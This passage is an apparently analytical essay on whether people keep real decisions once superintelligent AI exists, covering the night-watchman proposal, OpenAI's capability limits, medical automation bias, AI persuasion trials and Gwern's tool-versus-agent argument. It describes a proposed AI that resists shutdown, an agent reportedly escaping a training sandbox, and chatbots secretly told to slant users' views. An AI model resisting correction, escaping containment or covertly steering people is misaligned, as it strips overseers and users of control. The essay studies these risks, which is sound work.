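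2. Stay open to new instructions.
3. Carry out the latest instruction.

Herd admitted that this felt like a clumsy hack. It also leaves the AI with an incentive to influence what its operator asks for, so he would add careful instructions against that. He still thought the most promising approach was to use instruction-following AI as a stepping stone to value alignment. If the resulting system acted on people's values without waiting for instructions, people would keep their decisions only until it arrived.

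### A night watchman

A superintelligence could also leave most decisions with people if its job were narrow. In *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, Neyman (2025) borrowed the idea of a night-watchman state, which protects people from violence and theft and does little else. He imagined the major powers, such as the United States and China, agreeing on the duties of one superintelligence and checking that its builders had trained it to perform them. It would stop invasions, genocides and engineered plagues, and leave ordinary crimes to national authorities. For example, if it saw Russia preparing to invade Poland, it would tell Russia that the invasion couldn't succeed. If Russia went ahead, the superintelligence would destroy the weapons without injuring anyone.

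People would settle everything else, including whether to form a world government. This would deal with the number of choices better than any amount of consultation, because a system that has no part in running hospitals never has to ask the minister about hip and cataract operations.

However, Neyman's night watchman would also have to prevent rival superintelligences, stop countries from claiming distant parts of space too early, keep AI-enforced dictatorships from becoming permanent, and block underhand negotiating tactics. His example is the United States threatening to draw pictures of Muhammad unless Muslim countries sign a deal. A threat to raise tariffs is also unpleasant, so somebody has to decide which threats are out of bounds. Neyman suggests leaving this to a group of people like a court, or instructing the night watchman to simulate a particular panel of people and do what they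 would agree on. People would interpret the rules if there were a court, but a simulated panel would in practice leave the machine to interpret the limits of its own power.

The night watchman would also resist attempts to shut it down or change its aims, except through a procedure agreed in advance. Neyman thinks that changing its duties should require a consensus of the major powers. A weaker rule would let the first country that wanted a war switch it off. The comments under *Corrigibility* include the general point that an AI enforcing a treaty between two parties can't be corrigible by either of them, and the suggestion that a court might correct it instead. The night watchman would leave most decisions with people by removing almost all their control over a few.

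A larger gap in Neyman's proposal is that it does nothing to stop people from giving away the decisions they have left. The minister could hand her whole health service to another superintelligence without causing an invasion or a plague, the kinds of catastrophe the proposal is meant to prevent. One reader of the proposal listed gradual disempowerment among the catastrophes it leaves possible, but added that an enforced peace might reduce the economic competition that drives disempowerment.

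### Letting people develop on their own terms

*Human Agency in a Superintelligent World*, a forum post, tries to explain how people could keep their decisions even if a superintelligence ran everything around them. A machine can predict a person's choice or carry it out without taking it away, but it does take it away if it turns them into someone who would choose differently. The post therefore considers all the ways the person's life might go and excludes those in which something like a superintelligence or a "supercompetent swindler" changes who they are. The standard for the person's legitimate decisions is what they would decide across all the remaining lives.

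A faithful superintelligence would have a reason to hold back, because beyond some point its help would make the decision no longer the person's own. The person therefore has to do the hard thinking, but may ask for help along the way.

But these lives might exist only in the machine's calculations. If the system infers a woman's decision from ten thousand imagined lives, she has not seen her options or chosen between them, so she has not made a decision under the test for a person's decision. She may also choose differently in different lives. If she supports a flood wall in half of them and opposes it in the other half, something has to combine the results, and the post leaves that mostly to the imagined people themselves.

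The idea is more convincing as guidance for dealing with real people. A superintelligence could protect them from disaster and otherwise help only when they asked. One commenter objected that people would defer to the AI and never develop the skills needed for free will. Waiting to be asked would do little to prevent this if the AI immediately answered any question.

### What Alice decides

*What Success Might Look Like*, an essay from the blog *Working Through AI*, describes in more detail a person in charge of a superintelligence. Alice is the chief executive of a company that maintains an AI called SuperMind, but she can't understand the details of the AI's work. Bob, a copy of SuperMind that acts as her assistant, spends the night turning the company's latest research into demonstrations she can follow. AIs from another company probe his plans, and a human liaison officer called Charlie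 tries out the demonstrations. In the morning, Alice looks at the main figures for each department and questions Bob for a few hours while he alters the models in response. They agree on some key decisions for her to make, and she goes to lunch to think about them.

The essay doesn't specify what those decisions are. The only concrete project it describes is an enormous data centre that the company is building inside a mountain range. Suppose Alice has to choose whether to finish it this year or spend two more years moving it away from a village's water supply. She could understand what was at stake, since she can care about the village without knowing anything about the computers inside. She has time to think, she can refuse, and the company will do what she chooses. By the test for a person's decision, this one would be hers if Bob had shown her all the real options. The outside AIs make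 it more likely that he has, because they might notice a third site he left out.

Alice is less able to judge the research itself. If SuperMind chooses between two designs for its successor, she can learn what each is likely to do to people only from Bob's models. The essay responds that she should work at the right level of abstraction, as a shopper can tell that a product doesn't work without knowing how to make it. That is reasonable for a faulty kettle, which the shopper can return, but it is harder to judge a successor this way if its faults appear ten years later. Even if Alice spends many hours on the demonstration, she is mostly delegating that choice to SuperMind.

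It is also unclear how much her effort matters. If she stopped trying, the AIs would keep doing everything well for a long time, and the system would fail only if people in her position generally stopped trying. She is a bit like a voter, whose single ballot almost never changes the result even though the election would be meaningless if nobody voted. A footnote compares Bob's experience of people to that of a parent who lets a child make all the decisions in a game. The child's choices in such a game are real, but the parent usually decides when it ends.

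The author assumes that the technical and political problems can be solved, and offers the story as a goal rather than a forecast. Even in the story, the vast majority of people lead far less consequential lives than Alice, and many may get their status from something like a very advanced version of *World of Warcraft*.

### What company leaders promise

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, promised in November 2025 to build a superintelligence that would keep "humanity in the driving seat, always". *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman, 2025) proposes to do this by building systems for particular domains and restricting their autonomy. His best example is medical diagnosis, where Microsoft's system solved 85% of a set of very hard published cases and doctors solved at most about 20%. The patient still chooses the treatment after a diagnosis, so this kind of superintelligence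 would be a tool much like those Drexler and Aguirre proposed.

Suleyman also wants everyone to have an AI companion that gets things done and takes over much of the mental load of everyday life. This job is much more general, and a large part of that load consists of making decisions. He doesn't specify which restrictions on autonomy would apply to the companion. He acknowledges that nobody he has met has a reassuring answer to how people could contain and align a system designed to keep getting smarter than they are.

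Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made several similar statements in 2026. He said in a podcast interview that he hoped society and the models would evolve together, according to TechRadar's *The right approach is for people to deeply control the future*. He went further at the United Nations Security Council in September, saying that developers shouldn't train AI systems without a strong case that people would stay in control of them, according to Free Press Journal's *People Should Always Be In Control Of The Future* (2026). In early November he wrote that the need to keep control "should ultimately constrain AI progress". Two weeks later he called handing control to AI a "terrible idea" and warned that it could happen deliberately or by accident, according to EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026).

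On November 30, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went beyond these statements of principle and proposed a mechanism in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They would limit how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable themselves, and developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before crossing each threshold. Altman and Brockman argue that even with perfect alignment, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal (2026), *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). The head of a company trying to build superintelligence thus accepts that alignment alone may not keep people in charge, and he would limit its capability whatever its motives.

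OpenAI would measure progress partly by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. If a model gives each correct next word a probability *p*, and the average is over all the words in a test, then

perplexity = exp(−average of ln *p*)

A model that always gives the correct word a one-in-eight chance has a perplexity of 8, and one that always gives it a one-in-four chance has a perplexity of 4. Lower scores mean better prediction. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who suggested the measure, acknowledged that it is hard to compare between companies and misses the gains from letting a model reason before it answers. Perplexity also doesn't measure anything about people, so it can't show by itself how far a model has moved beyond their understanding. The first threshold would depend on whether developers can still monitor what their models do, which is more relevant, but developers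 could monitor a system perfectly while it made every decision.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, noted that the proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke it. Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, called it a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is a little harsh. OpenAI says it paused training of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped from a training sandbox, and that the pause hurt it competitively. The pause is some evidence that the company will stop after an accident, but stopping because a model that works well has become too hard to follow would be a more demanding test.

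### Choosing what to ask

All of these plans still require choosing which few decisions reach a person. Company boards, which are also short of time, keep a list of matters that only the board may decide. The minister could give her system such a list, with entries like "any change in who waits longest" and "anything we can't undo". The second entry would cover many of the plans that Herd's employee takes to her boss.

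Lists work badly when a large change happens in small steps. A maternity unit might lose one post in March, its night clinic in June and its consultant in October, each for a good reason, until the unit is gone. No single step was big enough to be on the list. A superintelligence should be better than a human civil servant at seeing where the steps lead, and it could help the minister decide by asking her in March whether she wants to keep the unit.

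She could also check its judgement by reviewing one random choice a day from those it made without asking her. If after 250 days she had found none she would have wanted to make herself, she could be 95% confident that such choices were fewer than about 1.2% of the total. That would expose a system that badly misjudged what she cared about, but a system making two million choices a day could still be making up to about 24,000 a day that she would have wanted to make herself.

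### Informing without steering

When the system does ask, even an accurate report can sway the minister, like the ones about the town's floods. Christiano's agent would avoid lies because people object to them, but she may not object to a report like that. SuperMind's designers train it never to control people to make their feedback more predictable, which would be a worse problem. Yet they also train it to like good feedback, and Bob revises his demonstrations after trying them out on Charlie. The revisions help Alice if they make the options clearer, but if they make the demonstrations more satisfying, Bob may learn to leave out an unwelcome option.

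One partial remedy is to separate the two jobs, so that the system explaining the options isn't rewarded for what Alice decides or how pleased she is. Another is to have the system disclose its influence. If it can predict how its wording will affect her, it can also tell her, for example, that she would probably have chosen the other site if the report had begun with the village. This wouldn't remove the influence, but it would warn her that her view was unsettled and that she might want to think for longer. An ordinary adviser could rarely give this warning, because he usually wouldn't know how his wording had affected her choice.

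### An order to stop asking

A commenter on Herd's 2025 post asked whether people could simply tell an instruction-following superintelligence to "take autonomous action to do the right thing", much like the prompt Scott Alexander suggested. A superintelligence that obeyed would take over the operator's other decisions, but it could refuse only by overruling this one, which she has clearly made.

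Herd's ranked list allows a compromise between the two. The order to stop asking is only the latest instruction, and following it ranks below staying open to new ones. The system would therefore stop asking, but she could tell it to start again whenever she liked. If she ordered it never to listen to her again, it would have to refuse, much as courts refuse to enforce a contract in which someone sells himself into slavery. This limits what she can decide today to protect what she can decide later, which seems a reasonable tradeoff for anyone who thinks human decisions are worth keeping.

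The right to start again can lose much of its value in the meantime. After ten years without questions, the minister may not know what her hospitals do or which instructions would make sense, and her officials may have forgotten too. The system could keep her able to use the right by bringing her a few decisions every month for practice, as airlines make pilots practise landings that an autopilot could handle. But if she had told it to stop asking altogether, the practice would go against her wishes.

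### Deciding by permission

A superintelligence that leaves decisions to people could presumably take them back. *What Success Might Look Like* is set at a time when people can no longer force AI to do anything, so Alice's authority depends entirely on SuperMind's willingness to obey. She may only appear to be in control.

But a queen's authority also depends on soldiers who could easily overpower her. She still decides whether to go to war if they would follow her orders to march or stay at home even when they thought her choice foolish. Similarly, Alice decides where the data centre goes if SuperMind would move it for her even though it considered the village unimportant. If SuperMind would obey her only when it agreed, it would be making the decision, even if it asked for her approval.

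The comparison is less comforting about what happens if obedience fails. Soldiers disagree with each other, some usually stay loyal, and a queen who fears a mutiny can often see it coming. Billions of copies of SuperMind began with the same training, so they might all change their behaviour together. Alice can test whether they obey her on small matters, such as the village's water, but she can't safely test whether they would obey an order they thought disastrous, and if she never gives one, she won't find out.

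## Do people still decide when the tool's judgement is better than theirs?

A tool can't disobey Alice in the way SuperMind might, because it only gives advice. She could reject that advice whenever she liked, but if it were nearly always right, she would usually be wrong to. Once she noticed this, she would have little reason to read the advice before approving it.

Doctors may be among the first people to face this question. On 22 October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, its system for diagnosing patients. MAI-DxO works step by step, as The Express Tribune's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) explains. It chooses which questions to ask about the patient's history and which tests to order, and updates its hypotheses as the results arrive. Most medical AI instead takes in all the symptoms, test results and scans at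 once. A program called an orchestrator organizes MAI-DxO's work by simulating a panel of clinical experts. In an earlier paper on the system, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), the orchestrator raised the accuracy of ordinary language models from several companies by an average of 11 percentage points.

For the new study, the researchers used 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and more ordinary ones from emergency departments. MAI-DxO found the expected diagnosis in 83% of the hard cases, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Physicians found it in 22% without reference materials and 36% with textbooks and the internet. On the emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%. The gap was narrower in another emergency study, described in Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors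 in ER diagnoses* (2026), where an OpenAI model was right or nearly right in 67% of cases and physicians in 55%.

If a system and a doctor make their mistakes independently, these scores imply how often only one of them would be right:

| Cases | System right | Doctor right | Only the system right, per 100 cases | Only the doctor right, per 100 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard cases, Microsoft | 83% | 36% | 53 | 6 |
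| Emergency cases, Microsoft | 80% | 47% | 42 | 9 |
| Emergency cases, OpenAI model | 67% | 55% | 30 | 18 |

On the hard cases, a doctor who always preferred her own diagnosis to the system's would lose 53 correct answers and gain 6. Even if she overrode the system only when she was right and it was wrong, accuracy would rise from 83% to just 89%. Her second opinion is much more useful alongside the OpenAI model.

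The Microsoft study leaves out some of what doctors contribute. It used simulated cases, had physicians work alone instead of in specialist teams, and didn't measure patient outcomes. On a real ward, a doctor may know that a patient is lying about how much he drinks. She would then be right to overrule the system, although she could do just as well by telling it what she knows. Microsoft plans a study with real patients at a Boston hospital to compare the system's assessments with doctors' independent ones.

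The doctor's signature also has uses that don't depend on her judgement being better than the system's. It gives the patient somebody to hold responsible, and the doctor may notice a gross failure, such as a diagnosis based on another patient's blood test. But she is checking the system's work, and the system has in effect already decided what is wrong with the patient.

### Wrong advice from a trusted source

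A person who checks a tool's advice is useful only if she notices its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomized trial that tested this in Pakistan from June to August 2025. The 44 physicians had all completed a 20-hour course on using AI, according to NEJM Clinician. Each worked through six invented cases and could consult or ignore ChatGPT's suggestions. One group received suggestions without errors, and the other received suggestions in which the researchers had planted clinically significant errors. About 70% of participants consulted the suggestions, and those who received flawed advice scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

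So neither the training nor the freedom to ignore the advice fully protected them. The trial was small, though, and because both groups had advice, it doesn't show how either would have done without it. The difference in their scores combines the help one group got from correct suggestions with the harm the other suffered from wrong ones.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a later trial of a remedy. In it, 72 physicians could consult ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, three of which came with deliberately wrong recommendations. The treatment group received prompts meant to improve what the paper calls trust calibration, or matching scrutiny to how accurate the recommendation is. This is the right aim, but it means scrutinizing systems less as they improve. Close checking is useful when half the recommendations are wrong, as they were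 in this trial. If only one in a hundred were wrong, a doctor who checked them all closely would find no error 99 times out of 100, and might do harm if she were too quick to object.

Let *e* be the share of the system's answers that are wrong, *h* the share of those errors that the doctor rejects, and *q* the chance that her replacement is right. Let *f* be the share of the system's correct answers that she rejects by mistake. Her veto raises accuracy only if

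*e* × *h* × *q* > (1 − *e*) × *f*

On Microsoft's hard cases, the system's error rate, *e*, is 17%. If she catches half the errors and her replacements are right 36% of the time, she improves on the system only if she rejects fewer than one in 27 of its correct answers. If the system were right 99% of the time, the limit would be about one in 550. As the system improves, her best policy gets closer to signing everything, which an observer couldn't distinguish from automation bias.

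She can limit the harm from a mistaken objection by ordering another blood test when she doubts the diagnosis, instead of replacing it. If she is wrong, the only harm is an unnecessary test. Her judgement then helps decide when to investigate further, which is useful even if the system is much better than she is at interpreting the results.

### Losing the skill to object

Relying on a tool may also make people worse at the work. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) studied four Polish centres that began using AI in late 2021 to help find growths in the colon. It compared more than 1,400 colonoscopies that doctors did without AI in the three months before the change and the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.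 If the patients in the two periods were alike, doctors missed every adenoma in about 60 more patients per thousand after the change.

The size of the fall is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The association held when the team allowed for patients' age and sex, according to figures from HMP Global Learning Network. However, this was an observational comparison of two periods, so anything else that changed at the centres could have contributed. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, urged caution for this kind of reason in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025). Romańczyk told Fortune (2025) that the result surprised him, and he could only speculate that over-reliance was part of the cause. But the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls a different study, by Okumura and colleagues, a reassuring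 signal about the same kind of tool.

Three months seems a short time for experienced doctors to forget how to recognize a growth. They may instead have got used to the machine pointing growths out, which would be easier to reverse. Either way, a doctor who looks less carefully will catch fewer of the system's errors, and her corrections will be worse. Both *h* and *q* fall, so she has even more reason to follow the system. A hospital could come to depend completely on the tool without anyone choosing that, because following it would be sensible at each point.

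### People and machines together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, a human and an AI working together did significantly worse than the better of the two alone, though many people had expected the combination to beat either one. Combinations did best where people alone outperformed the AI, and in creating content, according to MIT Sloan's summary.

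The designer Josh Clark concluded that people who do a task poorly also supervise it poorly. His example, from *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful* (2024), is spotting fake reviews. An AI alone was 73% accurate, and giving people the final decision made the results worse. This agrees with the inequality above, because people who are worse than the AI at a task are usually also worse at telling which of its answers to reject. Hardly any of the experiments used language models as capable as today's, but more capable models would make the supervisor's job harder.

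A newer result is more encouraging. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 written cases. Groups that mixed people and AI models were more accurate than groups made up only of people or only of models, because people and models make systematically different errors. Adding one AI model to a group of doctors improved accuracy, as did adding a doctor to a group of models.

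The two results are compatible, because combining independent opinions is different from giving one person a veto. Doctors who are right agree with each other, but there are so many illnesses that doctors who are wrong usually name different ones. Microsoft's emergency figures illustrate this, if we again assume independent errors and also assume that two mistaken doctors name the same wrong illness one time in ten. A single doctor who disagrees with the system is right about 15% of the time. But if two doctors separately reach the same diagnosis and the system names another, the doctors are right about 60% of the time and the system about 30%.

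Doctors can therefore still be useful in diagnosis alongside a better system, provided they write down their own answers before seeing the system's. But a formula or a vote combines the answers, so no single doctor decides what the patient has. If the system's accuracy rose to 99%, even the two doctors would usually be wrong to overrule it.

### Advice that steers

Diagnoses have right answers, at least in principle. Many decisions depend more on opinion, and a tool could influence those without being any better than people at judging what to do. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured how strong this influence can be in four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations.

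In the first experiment, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages about it for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers compared the change in ratings with the change after a chat on a neutral topic. Ordinary people moved their partners by 4.7 points, the best performers from a tournament of 1,154 people by 7.2, and 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, by 8.3. The AI systems moved people by about 13 points, although the debaters had chosen the issues and spent about eight paid hours preparing. Of the participants who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a person.

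The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much text it could produce. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write an average of 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words almost at once. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, its lead over debaters who had trained against it disappeared. A separate experiment tested behaviour, and AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real money for Save the Children.

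In these studies, researchers chose the topic and paid participants to talk with a system that was trying to persuade them. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion in more ordinary use in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They gave 3,160 American voters a chatbot and four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against the user's own view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everybody, whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. A second group used an unmodified chatbot and then had a single conversation with one that openly argued against their view. A third group used the unmodified chatbot and then had a single conversation about autumn.

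Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation moved them by 0.36. In a ballot on paying everybody $1,500 a month, the open conversation would have changed the vote by 21 percentage points. The covert campaign would have changed it by 1, an estimate the researchers couldn't distinguish from zero.

The covert chatbot had few chances to argue its case and raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations. Four in ten users never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to prompt it. When the chatbot did argue, it used a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 for the open chatbot. Users whose conversations offered more openings heard more arguments but were no more persuaded. They also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased than the control group did and were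 less willing to recommend it.

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger AI persuasion poses to democracies. That is reasonable for chatbots that people mostly use to plan trips and find recipes. It is less reassuring for a tool that people consult to make a decision, because they have already raised the subject themselves. A minister who asks about hip and cataract patients will read the whole answer, and any slant in it could still be hidden.

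A side experiment in the same study is closer to her situation. The researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which had secret instructions either to be balanced or to present social media more positively. The slanted version moved opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, of which 0.101 remained three weeks later. The initial shift was nearly half the effect of the open argument about basic income, though the comparison is rough because the topics and questions differed. The result suggests that a slanted adviser can have a substantial effect once people have asked for its advice.

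Warning people may not help much. Participants in the open conversation rated that chatbot as far more likely to be trying to persuade them, but it still moved them by 21 points. This makes it less likely that a system could protect Alice's decisions by disclosing its influence on her. Hackenburg's results suggest that limiting its reports to human length and speed might work better, though she would also get less information.

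A voter who learns a relevant fact and changes her view has still made a decision, and probably a better one. But the open chatbot in Velez's study moved supporters of basic income against it and opponents towards it. The two groups can't both have moved towards the better policy, although both may have ended up with a more balanced view. Hackenburg says in Falling Walls' *Breaking the Wall of AI Political Persuasion* that methods which make AI more persuasive also make it less accurate. An honest tool wouldn't try to persuade anyone. The experiments show that this honesty matters a lot, since people can't count much on their own resistance if developers fail to make the tool honest.

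### Answers that people can check

People can safely rely on an answer they could never have produced if checking it is much easier than finding it. Few people could quickly say which two whole numbers above 1 multiply to make 8,051, but anyone who hears "83 and 97" can confirm it on paper, whether or not the person who suggested them is clever or honest.

Machine-checked proofs apply the same principle on an enormous scale. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) reports that he found it with the company's AI, Claude. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, gives the proof's length as 17 million lines of Lean, a language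 in which a computer checks every step. A person reading one line a second for eight hours a day would need about 590 days to finish it. Nobody had to read it all, because the two communities, which maintain Lean and its mathematics library, certified the proof the day after its release, following several independent checks.

Mathematicians still have to trust the program that checks the proof and the formal statement of the theorem. The program is tiny compared with the proof, and they can compare its result with another checker's. They must read the formal statement to make sure it means the same as the hypothesis. They don't have to trust Claude, because the checker would have rejected the proof if Claude had slipped in a false step. But they still don't understand why the hypothesis is true, and the certificate doesn't include an explanation.

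Few plans in medicine, war or politics have such a checker. A general who asks a tool how to capture a bridge can have a computer confirm that the trucks carry enough fuel and that the timetable is consistent. But the plan may also depend on the defenders retreating, and no computer can prove that they will. As with the guaranteed-safe designs that Dalrymple and colleagues proposed, a proof about the plan would be only as good as the model behind it, and the enemy has every reason to behave differently from what the model predicts.

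Where proof is impossible, people can rely on a track record, provided that similar cases come up often and somebody learns how they turned out. If a tool handles 3,000 cases without an error, that is good evidence that it errs less than about once in a thousand similar cases. A large hospital can collect 3,000 cases of suspected appendicitis, and surgeons find out whether the appendix was inflamed. Biologists can likewise test Yudkowsky's unexplainable protein. But no country has fought enough comparable wars, or reformed its health service often enough, to provide such a record. People also often disagree about whether a reform worked, even after they have seen the results.

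Treatment lies somewhere between these cases. A doctor can check the tool's odds against trials that show how a drug worked in thousands of other people. But she can't treat the same patient twice to find out whether he would have done better with surgery.

### Aims and trade-offs

The man with prostate cancer can let the tool estimate the odds without letting it choose for him. Imagine that surgery would raise his chance of being alive in ten years by 3 percentage points and his risk of lasting incontinence by 20. If he cares only about these two effects, he should have the operation if

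0.03 × value of being alive > 0.20 × value of staying continent

which means that being alive in ten years would have to matter to him at least 6.7 times as much as staying continent. The tool's skill is a good reason to accept its 3 and its 20. It is no reason to accept a ratio that the tool has picked.

A very good tool might also offer evidence that bears on the ratio. For example, it could use data from thousands of former patients to show that most men adapt to incontinence better than they expect. He would want to hear this, and it might change his mind. But if he understands it and still dreads incontinence more, it is hard to say what fact he has got wrong.

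Trade-offs like this also hide inside questions that look technical. A fever in an emergency department may be flu or sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. If *p* is the probability of sepsis, *B* the benefit of treating a patient who has it, and *C* the harm of treating one who doesn't, the hospital should treat when

*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*)

If the benefit is nine times the harm, the threshold for treatment is 10%, and if it is nineteen times, the threshold is 5%. A tool that displays only "treat" or "don't treat" has a threshold built in, whereas one that displays a 7% chance of sepsis leaves the choice of threshold to the doctor and patient, or to whoever sets the hospital's policy.

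Decisions therefore stay human in substance to different degrees, depending on how much of the question is about what people want:

| Question | Why people can rely on the tool | What people still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Is this proof valid? | A computer checks every step. | What to prove, and whether the formal statement captures it |
| What illness does this patient have? | Tests and many past cases show how often the tool is right. | How sure to be before starting treatment |
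| Which treatment should he have? | Trials on other patients support the odds. | How to weigh a longer life against side effects |
| How should the army take the bridge? | Computers can check supplies and timing, but not the enemy's response. | Whether the bridge is worth the expected deaths, and how much risk to accept |
| Should hip or cataract patients wait longer? | Forecasts can show how long each group would wait. | Nearly everything else |

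People have the most left to decide on the questions near the bottom of the table, which are also the questions where a tool's steering is hardest to detect. A biopsy can show that a tool has misdiagnosed cancer, but if a tool nudges men towards surgery, no test can show any one of them what he would otherwise have chosen.

A hospital could still measure the problem across many patients. It could write two accurate reports on the same options, one opening with survival and the other with side effects, and show each patient one of them at random. If 60% chose surgery after the first report and 40% after the second, at least one patient in five would have chosen differently after reading the other report. The hospital wouldn't know which patients these were, so to help them it would have to offer everyone both reports and more time to choose.

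## Why are tools so often turned into agents?

A hospital that gave every patient two reports and an extra week to read them would treat people more slowly than one that let its AI system book the operations, and its managers would soon hear complaints about the delay. The pseudonymous writer Gwern argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that such comparisons would keep pushing people from tools to agents, whatever the risks. He thought agents would be worth more because they get things done without waiting for anyone, and would also become more intelligent than tools because acting is a good way to learn.

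### Approval as a bottleneck

People mostly want results, and advice is only a way of getting them. Gwern wrote that people who use Google Maps want to be at their destination without having driven there, rather than to have good directions. An investor can't act on advice about which share to buy in the next few microseconds, however good it is, and would rather have the profit.

His argument about speed uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering for how much a whole process gains when one step gets faster:

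speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p* / *s*)

Here *p* is the share of the time that the step takes, and *s* is how many times faster the step becomes. Dropping the step makes *s* infinite, so the overall speedup is 1 / (1 − *p*). If human approval takes 50% of the time, dropping it doubles the speed. If approval takes 10%, dropping it makes the process only 1.11 times as fast, and many firms would gladly give up that speedup to have somebody check the work.

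But approval doesn't stay at 10% when the machine improves. Suppose a system spends nine hours on a plan and a manager spends one hour approving it. Later versions of the system work faster, while she reads at the same speed as before:

| Machine's time | Manager's time | Approval's share of the total | Speed-up from dropping approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 hours | 1 hour | 10% | 1.11 times |
| 1 hour | 1 hour | 50% | 2 times |
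| 6 minutes | 1 hour | 91% | 11 times |

The manager is as quick and useful as before, but the hospital now gains far more by doing without her. Keeping her also limits the value of a better machine, because once approval takes half the total time, improving the machine can at most double the speed.

High-frequency trading is Gwern's clearest case, because prices can move before a person has read them. A firm that asked someone to approve each order would lose nearly every trade to firms that didn't. But without that approval step, people can't easily step in when something goes wrong. In August 2012, Knight Capital, an American trading firm, lost more than $400 million in under an hour because of faulty software. Gwern didn't find this very surprising, since no firm in that business could stay profitable with many people involved in its trading decisions.

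The calculation describes one job at a time, though. If the system can start its next plan while the manager reads the last one, she doesn't delay the work until plans arrive faster than one an hour. The hospital can then hire a second manager, so approval adds wages rather than delay. Wages are still a reason to drop approval, especially as machine time gets cheaper, but the hospital can weigh them against the value of a check. A trading firm that loses money by acting milliseconds late can't solve that by hiring more people. The pressure to drop approval should therefore be strongest where delay itself is expensive, and fairly weak for a decision like where to build a hospital, which can wait a week.

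Human approval can also make the results worse. In "advanced chess", a person plays with the help of a program. By Gwern's account, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By the early 2000s the programs did most of the playing. Their human partners no longer had to be grandmasters, but still helped a good deal by choosing among suggested moves. From around 2007, human mistakes, such as clicking on the wrong square, increasingly decided games. People now mostly prepare opening moves for the program.

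A doctor who can veto a much better diagnostic system may also stop adding accuracy, as happened in chess. But chess players all agree on what counts as winning, so the history of chess doesn't show how well people would choose between hip and cataract patients. Gwern's other example, that human error now causes most airline accidents, is weaker because accident figures leave out the crashes that pilots prevented.

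### Learning by acting

Gwern argues that a system learns more if it can choose which data to look at, how long to compute and which experiments to run. This argument about intelligence would apply even if nobody minded waiting for approval.

Suppose a laboratory knows that a drug starts to kill cells at some dose between 0 and 1,000 milligrams, and wants to find that dose to the nearest milligram. Testing doses at random would take on the order of a thousand tests, but ten are enough if the laboratory always tests the middle of the remaining range, because each result halves the range and 2¹⁰ is 1,024. In general, the number of tests falls from roughly 1/ε to log₂(1/ε), where ε is the error allowed as a fraction of the range. Real experiments are noisy, so the reduction is usually smaller.

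Most of Gwern's essay describes cases where such a choice helped. A program that has seen 99 pictures of dogs and one of a cat does better if it can ask for more pictures of cats. A network that decides how long to work on each question can work longer on the hard ones. AlphaGo first learned to predict moves from human games, but it went from professional to superhuman strength only by playing against itself, which took it through positions that never appeared in those games. Experts also avoid the worst mistakes, so a system that has studied only records of experts may respond badly after such a mistake. Gwern grants that systems that make all these choices are harder to build and can need much more computing power to train.

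Most of these actions take no decision away from anybody. A planner that chooses how long to compute can still give its plan to a minister and stop. Karnofsky's tool would tell people which further data would help and let them decide whether to collect it. This can work rather well in the laboratory, since a scientist can approve ten tests more easily than a thousand. Nobody could approve each game AlphaGo played against itself, but nobody needed to, because they were only games. The argument matters more when a system can learn only by trying things on people. No simulator of a health service is good enough to replace experience, so a system that learned to run a health service by trial and error would have to experiment on real waiting lists.

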